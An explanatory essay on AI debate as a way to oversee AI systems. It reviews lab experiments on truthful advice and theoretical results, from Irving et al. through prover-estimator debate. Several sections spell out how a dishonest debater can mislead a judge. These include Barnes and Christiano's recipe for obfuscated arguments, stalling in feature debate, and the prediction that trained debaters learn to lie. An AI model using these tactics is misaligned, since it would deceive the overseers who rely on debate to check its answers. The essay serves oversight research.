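Most of the extra information (73%) came from adviser 2's detector rather than from greater openness by adviser 1. The rise in adviser 1's use of the perfect detector was not statistically significant in the 2021 paper, but the version published in 2023 lists it among the findings. Some of the students who chose no detector may not have understood the game. When Wu and Ye excluded students who chose no detector more than twice in the last ten rounds, adviser 1 accounted for about half of the extra information.

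Adviser 1 had good reason to stay vague, because the other players did not always punish him for it. After his vague detector showed red, adviser 2's best reply was to use his own vague detector, but he did so only 56% of the time. He used the perfect detector 31% of the time and no detector 14% of the time. When two vague detectors conflicted, the judge correctly guessed blue in 77% of cases and guessed red in the rest. Both kinds of mistake helped adviser 1. At these rates, the vague detector would win him about 30 rounds in 100, the same as the perfect one. Ordinary mistakes by a rival and a judge can therefore remove the incentive to be open, even when nobody can lie.

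### From students to machines

People often tell the truth even when lying would benefit them. Experimenters regularly find that a single adviser reveals more than theory predicts, a pattern they call overcommunication. A common explanation is that people dislike lying, but this dislike is far from universal. In *Strategic information transmission and social preferences*, Cabrales, Feri and colleagues (2025) found that some participants seemed averse to lying, while others deceived their listeners even when the two had no conflict of interest.

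An AI system trained on human writing may at first show some of the same reluctance to lie, but training that rewards only winning does nothing to preserve it. The gain from matching reports in the mathematics experiment is therefore one of the results least likely to carry over to AI debaters. It depended on hostile advisers passing up a profitable lie, and a debater trained to win would probably learn to tell it.

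There is some evidence that people also become less honest with practice. In *Project selection with biased advice* (Martínez-Carrasco, Schmidbauer and Hamman, 2025), participants competed for funding by describing the quality of their own projects. They told the truth less often as they repeated the task, and less often when there were more competitors. The contest was not zero-sum, since the decision-maker could reject every project and wait for better ones, and each adviser knew only about his own project. Still, the result suggests that advisers may be more honest in a single short session than after long practice, and AI training involves far more practice than any laboratory session.

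Practice need not hurt the judge, however. In Arizona, adviser 1 used the perfect detector in 39% of the last ten rounds, compared with 34% overall. He was moving towards that game's equilibrium, which is full revelation. When lying carries no penalty and the judge cannot check anything, she learns nothing in equilibrium, so advisers who learn to play better will help her less. The results without a penalty for lying therefore probably overstate how much trained debaters would help a judge, and the Arizona result may understate it.

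The stakes were also low. Participants earned about $20 a session in Arizona and about €12 in Trento. A hostile adviser in the mathematics experiment may have told the truth partly because $2.75 was not worth the discomfort of lying. A developer can make the rewards and penalties in a debate as large as it likes relative to the other rewards in training. The $1 fine that worked on students is therefore weak evidence of how large a penalty an AI debater would need.

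In most of these experiments, the experimenters deliberately had advisers meet each judge only once. Advisers who deal with the same judge repeatedly could earn her trust, which may make them more honest, but they could also learn which mistakes she tends to make. The laboratory results leave out both effects, although an AI system in training usually faces the same judge many thousands of times.

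The messages were also simpler than those in a real debate. Most advisers could send only a letter, a number or the result of a test. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, question whether such restricted messages are enough for studying how people communicate. Only the sessions in which advisers gave reasons resembled an argument, and even there the student advisers knew the right answer only because the experimenter had shown it to them. They came from the same pool as their listeners and were probably no better at mathematics or persuasion. An AI debater could be far better than its judge at both, and its wrong reasons could be much harder to spot than a student's.

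## Narrowing a dispute to something the judge can check

In the mathematics experiment, the advisers' reasons helped mainly on easy problems, where listeners could probably check a step for themselves. AI debate is meant to let a judge check answers to hard questions too. One debater makes a claim, the other picks out a weak part of it, and the first has to defend that part with more detailed claims. They repeat this until they disagree about something simple enough for the judge to check.

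### Eight invoices

Suppose a bookkeeper reports that eight invoices total $40. The invoices are for $3, $5, $8, $2, $7, $4, $1 and $7, which add up to $37. An auditor who has seen every invoice disputes the reported total, but the judge has time to open only one invoice.

She asks the bookkeeper to split his total into a subtotal for the first four invoices and one for the last four. The subtotals have to add up to 40, or she will catch him at once. Since 40 is wrong, at least one subtotal must be false. The auditor picks a false one, and the bookkeeper has to split it in the same way.

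| Challenge | The bookkeeper's split | True figures | The auditor picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 + 22 = 40 | 18 and 19 | invoices 5 to 8 |
| 2 | 14 + 8 = 22 | 11 and 8 | invoices 5 and 6 |
| 3 | 7 + 7 = 14 | 7 and 4 | invoice 6 |

The judge opens invoice 6, finds $4 instead of $7, and rules against the bookkeeper. She has checked three small sums and one invoice. The bookkeeper could have put the error elsewhere or spread it over several invoices, but he could not get rid of it, because two true subtotals never add up to a false total. If he had given the correct total, $37, he could have answered every challenge truthfully.

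Each challenge halves the number of invoices in dispute, so a thousand invoices take ten challenges and a million take twenty. If only one of a million entries were false, a judge who had no auditor and opened one invoice at random would almost never find it.

When the judge couldn't check any claims, a hostile adviser could keep the judge from learning anything by saying whatever a friendly adviser would have said if the facts had been different. The bookkeeper does the same thing here by reporting exactly the figures an honest bookkeeper would report if invoice 6 were for $7. But his account includes a claim about invoice 6, and the judge can open it. This one check is enough to expose him, as long as the rules force the dispute to end at that invoice.

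The auditor also has to know where the error is. If the auditor had challenged the first four invoices, the bookkeeper could have told the truth from then on and won. An auditor who chose at random would reach the false invoice only one time in eight.

Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers. One debater states how many primes there are below some limit, such as 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion). Forty challenges reduce the dispute to a single number, and the judge only has to test whether that number is prime, which a computer can do quickly.

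Sometimes the judge doesn't have to check anything. Irving and colleagues also tried an informal game in which two people argued about whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog. The judge could not see the photograph, and each debater could reveal one pixel. If one debater falsely claimed that a pixel was green, the other could reveal it and win. A debater who left the pixel covered was in effect admitting that the claim was true. The honest player tended to win, though the researchers ran no formal experiment.

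### Why it matters that the debaters take turns

Irving and colleagues measured the power of debate with complexity theory, which sorts questions by how much time or memory a computer needs to answer them. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube.

One adviser can help such a judge by giving her a proof. NP is the class of questions for which every yes answer has a proof that she can check in polynomial time. Whether a very large sudoku has a solution is in NP because a completed grid is easy to check. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of turns. Computer scientists expect PSPACE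 to be much larger than NP.

Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge who gets the right answer from a debate of polynomial length if both debaters play perfectly. With a single adviser who can only give her a proof, a polynomial-time judge is limited to problems in NP.

Suppose one debater claims that White can force checkmate within 20 moves from a certain chess position. A written proof has to answer every move Black could make at every turn. If Black has 30 legal moves at each of 19 turns, that makes about 10²⁸ games. In a debate, the second debater plays Black and chooses the best defence he can find, so the judge watches one game and only has to know the rules.

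Let H(q, x) be the judge's verdict on question q after she hears the statement x. With one adviser, the answer is yes if there is some x that she accepts, written ∃x H(q, x). If a second debater may reply with y, the first needs a statement that the judge accepts whatever the reply, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further exchange adds another "there is" and another "for every". Any PSPACE question can be written in this form with polynomially many quantifiers, so the proof is very short. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to work on "alternating" computers by Chandra and others in 1981.

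The comparison with NP understates what a judge can learn from a single adviser. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) recall Adi Shamir's theorem that a judge who can interrogate one adviser with randomly chosen questions can decide everything in PSPACE too. But that method rewrites the whole question as algebra. It fails if part of the answer depends on human judgement, such as whether a clause in a contract is fair, because a person can't judge a clause that exists only as a point in an algebraic formula. Two competing debaters avoid this problem because they only bring the judge ordinary questions about actual clauses. In theory, then, the second adviser is most valuable for questions that can't be turned into pure mathematics.

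### What the 2018 result assumes

The debaters in the theorem have unlimited computing power and never miss a good argument. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect real systems to answer every question in PSPACE. They also worried that a stronger debater could tell lies that a weaker one could not refute, and proposed to prevent this by having a model debate a copy of itself.

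The theorem assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. This is demanding because a long dispute comes down to one final check, and an error there can reverse the verdict. Later work examines this problem for judges with systematic biases.

The judge may also have to check steps that contain words she doesn't understand. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the debaters agree that left adjoints are unique, that forgetful functors are unique, and that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor. One debater then denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who has never heard these terms can see that he is wrong, because the free functor's uniqueness follows from what he has already accepted. Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy, and one can reasonably doubt that people can do this reliably for hours.

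The judge must also hold the debaters to what they have said. In the argument about a holiday, suppose the debater who proposed Alaska hears the case for Bali and replies, "Wait, no, Hawaii." That debater should lose, even if Hawaii is the best choice, because it has abandoned its answer. In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, the honest debater's win rate fell from 88.9% to 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to one false digit.

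### Keeping the honest side's work feasible

For many PSPACE questions, the honest debater can't help the judge because it can't tell which half of a claim is wrong. In the prime-counting game, for example, it has to know the exact number of primes in each half of the range, and the work of counting them grows exponentially with the number of digits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed debates in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computation, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. They call these debates doubly efficient because the honest debater's work is feasible and the judge's work is much smaller still. The debates cover a narrower range of questions, because each question must have a step-by-step procedure or argument that people could check in full if they had enough time.

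A lawyer could check every sentence of a long contract, for example, but doing so for each of the thousands of contracts a model writes in training would cost too much. Checking a few sentences at random would not be enough, because a very small error can be expensive. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a misplaced comma that cost the US government $38.4 million.

In their simplest design for questions of this length, debater A carries out the whole procedure and writes down every step. Debater B then points to one step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In the invoice example, the bookkeeper would write down all eight amounts and all seven sums at the start, and the auditor would name one false entry. This takes one challenge instead of three.

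If A is right, it only has to carry out the procedure once. If A is wrong, B can carry it out once and compare the results. Neither has to think through every argument the other might make. Extra computing power does not help the liar, because any record that ends in a wrong answer must contain a false step.

The rules also let the participants question separate copies of a debater that cannot see each other's answers, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call cross-examination. A liar then can't adjust its story to suit the latest challenge, because its copies would contradict one another.

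This design assumes that each step has one right answer. But people often disagree about whether a study is badly flawed, which creates a loophole that Irving and colleagues noticed in 2018. If some steps depend on chance, a dishonest debater can choose a lucky outcome every time. Each outcome is plausible on its own, like one coin landing heads, but together they can be as unlikely as twenty heads in a row, about a one-in-a-million chance.

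Brown-Cohen and colleagues closed this loophole with a second design. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and the procedure is to collect the published studies, discard the flawed ones and combine the rest. A round goes like this:

1. Debater A states the probability that a person would answer yes at the next step, such as a 75% chance that a reader would find a clear flaw in a particular study.
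2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the result is 0.75 or less, A records a yes, and otherwise a no. One honestly random number is enough to make the result random, so neither debater can choose it.
3. Debater B either lets the debate continue or stops it. B should stop it only if A has departed from the procedure, for instance by stating a wrong probability.
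4. If B stops the debate, the judge puts this one question to many people. A wins if the share who say yes is close to 75%, and B wins if it isn't.

If B never stops the debate, the judge accepts the answer at the end of A's record. If B does stop it, B almost always loses when A is honest and almost always wins when A has just stated a seriously wrong probability.

The debater with the right answer is guaranteed to win at least 60% of the time, whatever its opponent does. The judge can get a more reliable verdict by holding the debate repeatedly and following the majority. In 101 separate debates, a debater with a 60% chance of winning each one would win most of them about 98% of the time.

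The guarantee requires that small errors don't add up to a large one. If all the probabilities in the procedure change by at most one percentage point, the chance that it ends in a yes must change by at most K points, for some fixed K. The number of people the judge has to ask grows with the square of K, but not with the length of the procedure. This is what Brown-Cohen and colleagues mean by a constant amount of human judgement.

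The number of answers the judge needs can be constant and still be large. With the numbers in the published design, and K equal to 1, she would need about 20 million answers to the disputed question. The proof uses generous safety margins, so a practical version could probably need far fewer. But she has to distinguish probabilities that differ by a fraction of a percentage point, which can't be done with a small sample. If K is as large as the number of steps, as it can be when errors accumulate, the design doesn't reduce her work.

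The debaters also have to predict very accurately what people would say. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people consistently answer some questions wrong. Their results also don't cover arguments too long for anyone to check. If the debaters had unlimited power, a dishonest one might produce a false argument whose flaw the honest one could not feasibly find.

### When spot checks are enough

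Some conclusions do not depend on any single step, and for these the judge may not need a rival. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that a developer can count on having two equally able models, at least one of them truthful. They study a single adviser who reports the result of a procedure based on human answers, where changing a small share of the answers would not change the result. If that share is 1%, a false result requires false answers to more than 1% of the questions, and a judge who checked 300 answers at random would find at least one false answer about 95% of the time. Their actual method needs further safeguards, since the adviser could also misreport which questions the procedure asks.

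They also cite a proof that no single-adviser method of this kind can work for every procedure that relies on human judgement. If the result depends on every answer being right, a judge with only one adviser would have to check them all. For example, if one comma can ruin a contract, the judge needs a rival adviser who knows where that comma is.

Li and colleagues use the same idea inside a debate when the challenger knows that a claim is false but not which part of it. Suppose both sides agree that a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and debater A says that 66 do. If the claim is false, no more than 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of A's 66 do not. A challenger who picks one of the 66 at random has about a one-in-four chance of finding a paper that A miscounted. But if A had listed exactly 50 supporting papers, a single miscounted paper would overturn the claim, and a random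 pick might find it only one time in 50. Their rules therefore let the challenger win by showing that A's argument is this fragile.

The paper also proves that no other design can do better by more than a constant factor if the debaters can learn about human judgement only by asking for people's answers. Robustness is therefore more than a convenience of the paper's method.

### How little the judge has to read

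*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how much of a debate the judge has to read. It defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits she must read from the debaters' statements and the question's data to be sure of the right answer. As in the 2018 paper, the debaters have unlimited computing power.

Any fixed-length yes-or-no computation can be drawn as a network of gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Debater A writes down the output of every gate. Debater B gives the number of one gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads that number, then the gate's output and its two inputs, and checks whether the inputs produce that output. Naming one of m gates takes log₂ m bits, so she reads log₂ m + 3 bits. For a million gates that is about 23 bits, and for a trillion it is about 43.

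She cannot do much better. If the answer depends on all n bits of data, she has to read at least log₂ n of them, or about 20 for a million bits. Each bit she reads determines where she looks next, so a judge who reads three bits can look at no more than seven places across all the paths she could take. An eighth bit of data would never affect her verdict, even in cases where it should. Choosing places at random hardly helps, since a judge who accepts being wrong up to a third of the time still has to read at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

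The main theorem shows that the questions a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log n are exactly those in PSPACE, the class from the 2018 result, if she may also have some fixed extra information for each length of question. So if a debate of polynomial length can settle a question, a debate in which the judge reads very little can settle it too.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million bits of data require only about 20 queries, however hard the question. This is a little too optimistic, because 20 is the minimum and their method needs more as the computation grows. But the difference between 20 and 43 queries is tiny compared with a trillion steps of computation.

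More importantly, nearly everything the judge reads is B's directions to the disputed gate, and only three bits are evidence about who is right. The saving therefore comes almost entirely from B's ability to find the error. The count also leaves out the work of writing down a trillion values. A gate can be checked instantly, but a step in a human argument may be a page of text that takes an hour to judge.

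### When the debaters can only reveal facts

In the debates described so far, a debater can make claims about things the judge hasn't seen, such as "the last four invoices come to $22". Kovařík and Carey show how much harder judging becomes without such claims.

In the paper's general model, called a debate game, two debaters who know all the facts choose their answers at the same time. They then take turns arguing, the judge makes one check, and she rewards the debater whose answer she prefers. A debate is truth-promoting if every equilibrium leads to the right answer. The paper analyses in detail a simple case called feature debate, in which each debater can only reveal N individual facts, or features. It assumes these features are genuine, because a rival could point out a false one and the judge could check it.

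The judge then estimates the answer, a number between 0 and 1, by averaging over the possibilities that fit the facts she has seen. She does not consider why the debaters chose those facts. Each debater's score is the distance from her estimate to the rival's answer, minus the distance from her estimate to the debater's own answer.

If the debaters give different answers, one wants the judge's estimate to be high and the other wants it to be low. Speaking second is an advantage, so even when both debaters play their best, the final estimate can depend on the order. It can't be lower when the debater pushing it up speaks second than when the debater pushing it down does. The two possible estimates are called minimax values, because each debater does the best they can against the other's best reply. Kovařík and Carey prove that when a coin toss decides who speaks first, the debaters' best answers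 are exactly those between the two values.

If the answer depends on at most N features, either debater alone can reveal all of them. A debater pushing the estimate up can then keep it from ending below the truth, and one pushing it down can keep it from ending above the truth. Both minimax values equal the truth, so the debate is truth-promoting.

This can fail if there is one more relevant feature. Suppose there are three switches, each equally likely to be on or off, and the question is whether an odd number are on (1 for yes, 0 for no). Each debater can reveal two facts, so N is 2. Together they could show the judge all three switches.

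Suppose the true answer is 1. One debater says 1 and reveals two switches. The other says ½ and spends its turns on irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the wall. The last switch is as likely to be on as off, so the judge's estimate stays at ½. The honest debater scores 0 − ½ = −½, and the staller scores +½. If both debaters gave the true answer, either could gain by changing its answer to ½ and stalling. In equilibrium both answer ½, which is always wrong by ½. The same thing happens with any number of switches, as long as there is one more than a single debater can reveal.

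Stricter rules would make this judge harder to stall. Suppose the debaters had to answer yes or no, and the judge ruled against any debater who revealed no switches while one remained hidden. The honest debater could then always win by revealing switches until all three were visible or its opponent was caught stalling. Kovařík and Carey's result therefore depends partly on the judge taking evidence at face value, like an employer who doesn't ask why an applicant hasn't shown a certificate.

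On other questions, whoever speaks last has the advantage. Suppose ten lights are all on, but the judge believes that each has only a 1% chance of being on. She wants to know whether an odd number are on, and each debater can reveal one fact. She ends up about 92% sure that the number is odd if the debater arguing for "odd" speaks second, but only about 9% sure if the other debater does. Every answer between 9% and 92% is then equally good for the debaters, so she learns almost nothing from their answers.

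Kovařík and Carey suggest a test based on this effect. If reversing the order of speaking changes the debaters' scores a lot, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. But passing the test doesn't show that a debate is a good guide. In the debate about three switches, the order makes no difference and the judge still learns nothing.

Even when every fact counts separately as evidence, limiting how many facts each debater can present can favour the wrong side. Suppose three pieces of evidence for a claim each multiply the odds in its favour by 8, and 20 pieces against it each halve them. Starting from even odds, all the evidence together puts the odds at about 2,000 to 1 against the claim. If each debater can present only three pieces, the judge will put the odds at 64 to 1 in favour.

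A liar may also waste its opponent's turns by revealing a fact that looks damning until the honest debater reveals another that explains it. If the explanation takes several facts, each such objection uses more of the honest debater's turns than the liar's, and the judge may lose patience before hearing the full explanation.

Kovařík and Carey think that broader claims, which the judge can hold the debaters to, may be critical to the success of debate. In the three-switch example, if debater A has to state the position of every switch and B can win by pointing to a false one, the judge checks at most one switch and always gets the right answer. The same rule works for a thousand switches, whereas a feature debate would take each debater a thousand turns. However, B has to know which position is false.

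## When the honest side cannot find the flaw

The auditor in the invoice example had seen every invoice and always knew which subtotal was false. In harder disputes, a debater may know that a conclusion is wrong without knowing which step contains the error. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest human debaters could often create this situation on purpose.

### The physics debates

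Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. They recruited judges online and kept those who passed a short test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong. These judges could follow an argument but probably couldn't solve the problems themselves.

Dishonest debaters first used familiar tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. Evasive debaters had to list specific claims, one of which became the subject of the next round. If a debater used a vague statement in two senses, the opponent could expose this by questioning the debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to that statement.

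One tactic, the obfuscated argument, still worked after all the changes. The dishonest debater split the case for a false answer into many plausible claims, and neither side could tell which of them was wrong. To make such an argument, the debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. It then asserts both the claim and that the claim implies the answer. Because the answer is false, one of these two statements must be false, but neither debater knows which. The dishonest debater then defends each statement by repeating these steps.

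The recipe works perfectly in formal logic. Let F be a false statement, and let A be a statement that is equally likely to be true or false. The debater asserts "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second statement is false, and if A is false, the first one is. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 statements, of which exactly one is false, and each has a better than 99.9% chance of being true.

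Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. A fast test can show that a certain 617-digit number is not prime. A liar who says it is prime can pick a number X and claim that no factor lies below X and none lies above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number. RSA encryption relies on that being infeasible.

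As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics problem they were studying. They published sample arguments but no win rates, and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. So the experiments show that people can build these arguments, but not how often the arguments would decide a debate.

### One faulty step in a thousand

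Suppose an argument for a false conclusion depends on 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is wrong. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but has no idea where the error is, and it has time to test only ten steps. It has a 1% chance of finding the error. If it fails, it can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater would say the same about a sound argument of equal length.

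The judge needs a rule for cases in which the critic finds nothing. The table shows how often the argument wins under each rule.

| If the critic finds no flaw, the judge | False argument wins | Sound argument wins |
|---|---|---|
| accepts the argument | 99% | 100% |
| rejects the argument | 0% | 0% |

The first rule lets nearly every false argument through, and the second makes long arguments useless. Weighing the evidence doesn't help much either. A judge who began 50% sure that the argument was sound should be only 50.3% sure after ten clean tests, and she would need about 950 to be 95% sure.

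The first rule does reward honesty slightly more, but using a very large penalty for exposed errors to deter lies would also punish honest debaters, because the judge makes mistakes. If she wrongly rejects one sound step in 100, ten tests will lead her to reject 9.6% of sound arguments and 10.5% of false ones, so the penalty would fall on both almost equally. Barnes and Christiano found that a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single claim, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

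Honest arguments can be as long as dishonest ones, so the judge can't solve the problem by distrusting long arguments. One honest physics argument had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. An honest debater may also have reached its answer by a shortcut that the judge wouldn't accept, so it has to build a longer argument for her. In the factoring example, it could perhaps explain why a mistake in its own proof would be much easier to find than a factor. A physics expert may have only a feeling, from solving many problems, that the other side's approach is messy.

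Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument if it is short enough for the debaters to search for errors, or if it is robust, meaning that its conclusion is false only if many of its steps are. If a false conclusion required at least 100 of the 1,000 steps to be wrong, testing ten steps at random would reveal an error about 65% of the time.

This greatly reduces what debate can do in theory. The 2018 theorem about PSPACE assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano argue that with realistic debaters, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions in a class called MA, for which one adviser writes out a proof and a program that can use random numbers checks it. A rival may still save the judge a lot of reading, as in the doubly efficient debates of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, but in those debates one debater must first write out the whole argument.

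### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

One early idea was to catch the liar bluffing. In the factoring example, the critic could multiply two secret primes and ask a fresh copy of the liar whether the product has a factor in a given range. If the copy claims to know, the critic can expose it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes this method. It also describes a type of problem where the method fails because nobody can produce a convincing question together with its answer.

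Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, instead changed what the critic has to do. One debater, the prover, gives an answer and breaks it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, never has to find an error and only states how likely each subclaim is to be true. The debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator states how likely each possible answer is. The prover earns more if the estimator gives its answer a higher probability.
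2. The prover breaks the claim into a few subclaims. It also says whether the estimator's probability for the claim was too high, too low or about right.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together. These imply a new probability for the original claim.
4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction the prover named, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses.
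5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 on it. In the last round, the judge decides the remaining subclaim herself, and her verdict replaces the implied probability.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, and the stakes grow by a fixed factor each round.

For example, suppose both sides agree that a bridge is safe if at least two of three inspections were sound. In fact all three were, and the prover truthfully says the bridge is safe. The stakes are 4 points for the first payment, 6 for the consistency check and 9 for the judge's check. The estimator can be honest, or it can start by claiming the bridge is only 40% likely to be safe. The table shows the prover's average points.

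| | Honest estimator | Lies, then tells the truth | Lies throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate that the bridge is safe | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Estimate that each inspection was sound | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| First payment | 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Consistency check | 0 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Judge's check | 0 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Prover's total | 4 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the last column, the estimator claims there is a 60% chance that two of the three inspections, chosen at random, were unsound. This claim passes the consistency check because it matches the estimator's figure for the bridge, but the judge then looks at one inspection and finds it sound. The estimator loses 1.2 points for each of the two lies.

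Now suppose the bridge is unsafe, and the prover says it is safe and supports this with a 1,000-step argument containing one false step that neither debater can locate. The estimator gives the bridge a 0% chance of being safe and each step a 99.9% chance of being true. These figures are consistent, since one false step is enough to make the argument fail, so the prover has earned nothing so far. It must now pick a step and say whether the estimate for that step is too low or too high. If it says "too low", it gains 0.009 points in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 8.991 in the other, which averages zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. If the prover had admitted that the bridge was unsafe, it would have earned 4 points.

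### Why the argument has to be stable

The same estimates can defeat a true argument. If the bridge is safe and all 1,000 steps are true, a lying estimator can still give 0% for the bridge and 99.9% for each step. Each step estimate is off by only 0.1 percentage points, so the honest prover earns 0.009 points instead of 4.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest prover's argument to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. For the three inspections, ρ is 1.5. For a claim that most of a group of papers support, when two thirds of them do, it is 4. For 1,000 steps that must all hold, it is 1,000. (The first version of the paper defined stability differently, which made its main theorem wrong, and the version of July 2026 corrects this.)

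The stakes must grow by a factor of ρ each round, as they did from 4 to 6 to 9. In principle ρ could be 1,000, but the honest prover's guaranteed payoff would then be a millionth of the final stake, too small to distinguish from random variation in training.

With d rounds of splitting and a largest stake of 1, the theorem has two parts:

- If the prover can answer every subclaim and its argument is stable, it can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) by being honest. This holds even if the estimator has unlimited computing power.
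- For every strategy the prover might use, some estimator can hold its average payoff to about 1/ρ^(d+1) multiplied by the share of questions it answers correctly. This doesn't require stability.

In the bridge example, d is 1 and the guaranteed payoff is 4/9 of the largest stake. The second part is reassuring because it means the method can miss a true answer but doesn't reward false ones. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and the amount rises roughly eightfold with each subclaim added to a round. A real debate would therefore have to split 1,000 steps over several rounds.

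### The estimator needs the right reply

In the second part, each dishonest strategy has an estimator that defeats it, but different strategies may require different estimators. Suppose the prover planted the error in the 1,000-step argument and knows where it is. If the estimator still gives every step a 99.9% probability, the prover can direct the judge to the false step, say "too high" and earn almost 9 points, more than twice the honest payoff.

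Irving addressed this case in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), an online summary of the method. He wrote that the estimator has to know what the prover knows, which is plausible if both are copies of one model but not if the prover is stronger. In the theorem, the estimator can use the prover's abilities when making its estimates.

The guarantee therefore applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other chooses the best reply. If the questions have stable arguments that the prover can give, the prover answers nearly all of them correctly in every such equilibrium. But the proof shows only that a good reply exists. It builds the estimator by repeatedly correcting its probabilities until the prover can't tell them from the truth, and each correction uses true answers that nobody has. Brown-Cohen and colleagues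 suggest updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, to give it time to find a good reply. If the estimator falls behind, the prover may benefit from dishonesty for a while.

Barnes praised the mathematics in the same comments but said the method does not solve her original examples. She had asked how to tell a long honest argument from an obfuscated one, and prover-estimator debate rejects both if they are fragile. Her objection seems right. The method removes the reward for obfuscation, which is a gain, but an honest debater whose only argument has 1,000 essential steps still can't win. It is unclear how common such cases are. Irving thought experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem, so the fact that they seldom report it is little evidence that it is rare.

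### Honesty that doesn't depend on the opponent

Li and colleagues give a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems, and their rules don't require debater B to provide probabilities. B either wins by showing that A's argument is too fragile or challenges one of A's subclaims, chosen at random. The debaters then repeat this on that subclaim until they reach one the judge can check herself.

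The measure of fragility, called fractional block sensitivity, equals the ρ in the definition of stability. One way to calculate it is to give each subclaim a weight so that every set of errors that could reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. If the conclusion needs all of 1,000 steps to hold, a single error reverses it, so every step needs a weight of 1 and ρ is 1,000. If the conclusion needs at least two of three inspections to be sound and all three are said to be sound, any two errors reverse it, so a weight of ½ for each is enough and ρ is 1.5.

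B can also use the weights to pick a subclaim, without knowing which subclaims are false or anything about A's strategy. If A's claim is false, its false subclaims have a total weight of at least 1 out of ρ, so B has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one if it picks in proportion to the weights. Over d rounds, B has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of reaching a false statement that the judge can check.

Suppose every claim rests on a two-thirds majority of 99 subclaims, and the argument is five levels deep. Checking everything would take about 9.5 billion judgements. A single debate catches a false answer at least one time in 1,024, so about 3,100 debates would catch it 95% of the time.

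Honesty is now a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the opponent does. An honest A with a stable argument wins every time, and B can defeat any false claim with near certainty if the debate is repeated often enough. The guarantee also holds for each question, whereas a prover-estimator debate could go wrong every time on some small group of questions. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable because neither debater has to keep adjusting to the other's latest strategy.

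None of this solves the problem with the fragile argument. If A presents 1,000 essential steps at once, ρ is 1,000. If A instead splits them in half in each of ten rounds, ρ is only 2 per round, but the overall chance of reaching the error is still about one in 1,000.

The proof that no other design can do much better treats human judgement as a black box, which the debaters can query but not inspect. However the judge chooses her checks, a false argument could have its errors where she is least likely to look. With m checks, her chance of finding an error is then at most m/ρᵈ. In the five-level example, the judge needs at least 920 checks to be right 95% of the time, even if an honest B helps her and she can see the whole argument.

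Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires giving up the black-box assumption, which all earlier theoretical work on debate shares. The assumption will be hard to replace because nobody can rewrite a person's judgement as algebra. Another possibility is to make more use of what B has learned. A trained model has learned a lot about how people judge things, which may help it find where an argument is weak, but the proof doesn't take this into account.

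### Knowledge that nobody can spell out

Treating human judgement as a black box allows for intuitions that people can't fully explain, but the intuitions of AI systems are a separate problem. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a model that has learned efficient shortcuts from an enormous amount of data. It might solve a problem in 1,000 steps that no person can check. Explaining each step might take another 1,000 steps that a person could check, so the full explanation would have a million. The debaters could expand only the step they disagree about, for a total of 2,000, but this works only if the critic knows which step to dispute.

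Barnes gives the example of a model that learned to translate without seeing any translated text. It may translate a sentence correctly but be unable to give a short argument for the translation, just as a fluent speaker can tell that a phrase sounds wrong without being able to explain why. Barnes and Christiano think experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something they could not prove to a layperson in a reasonable time.

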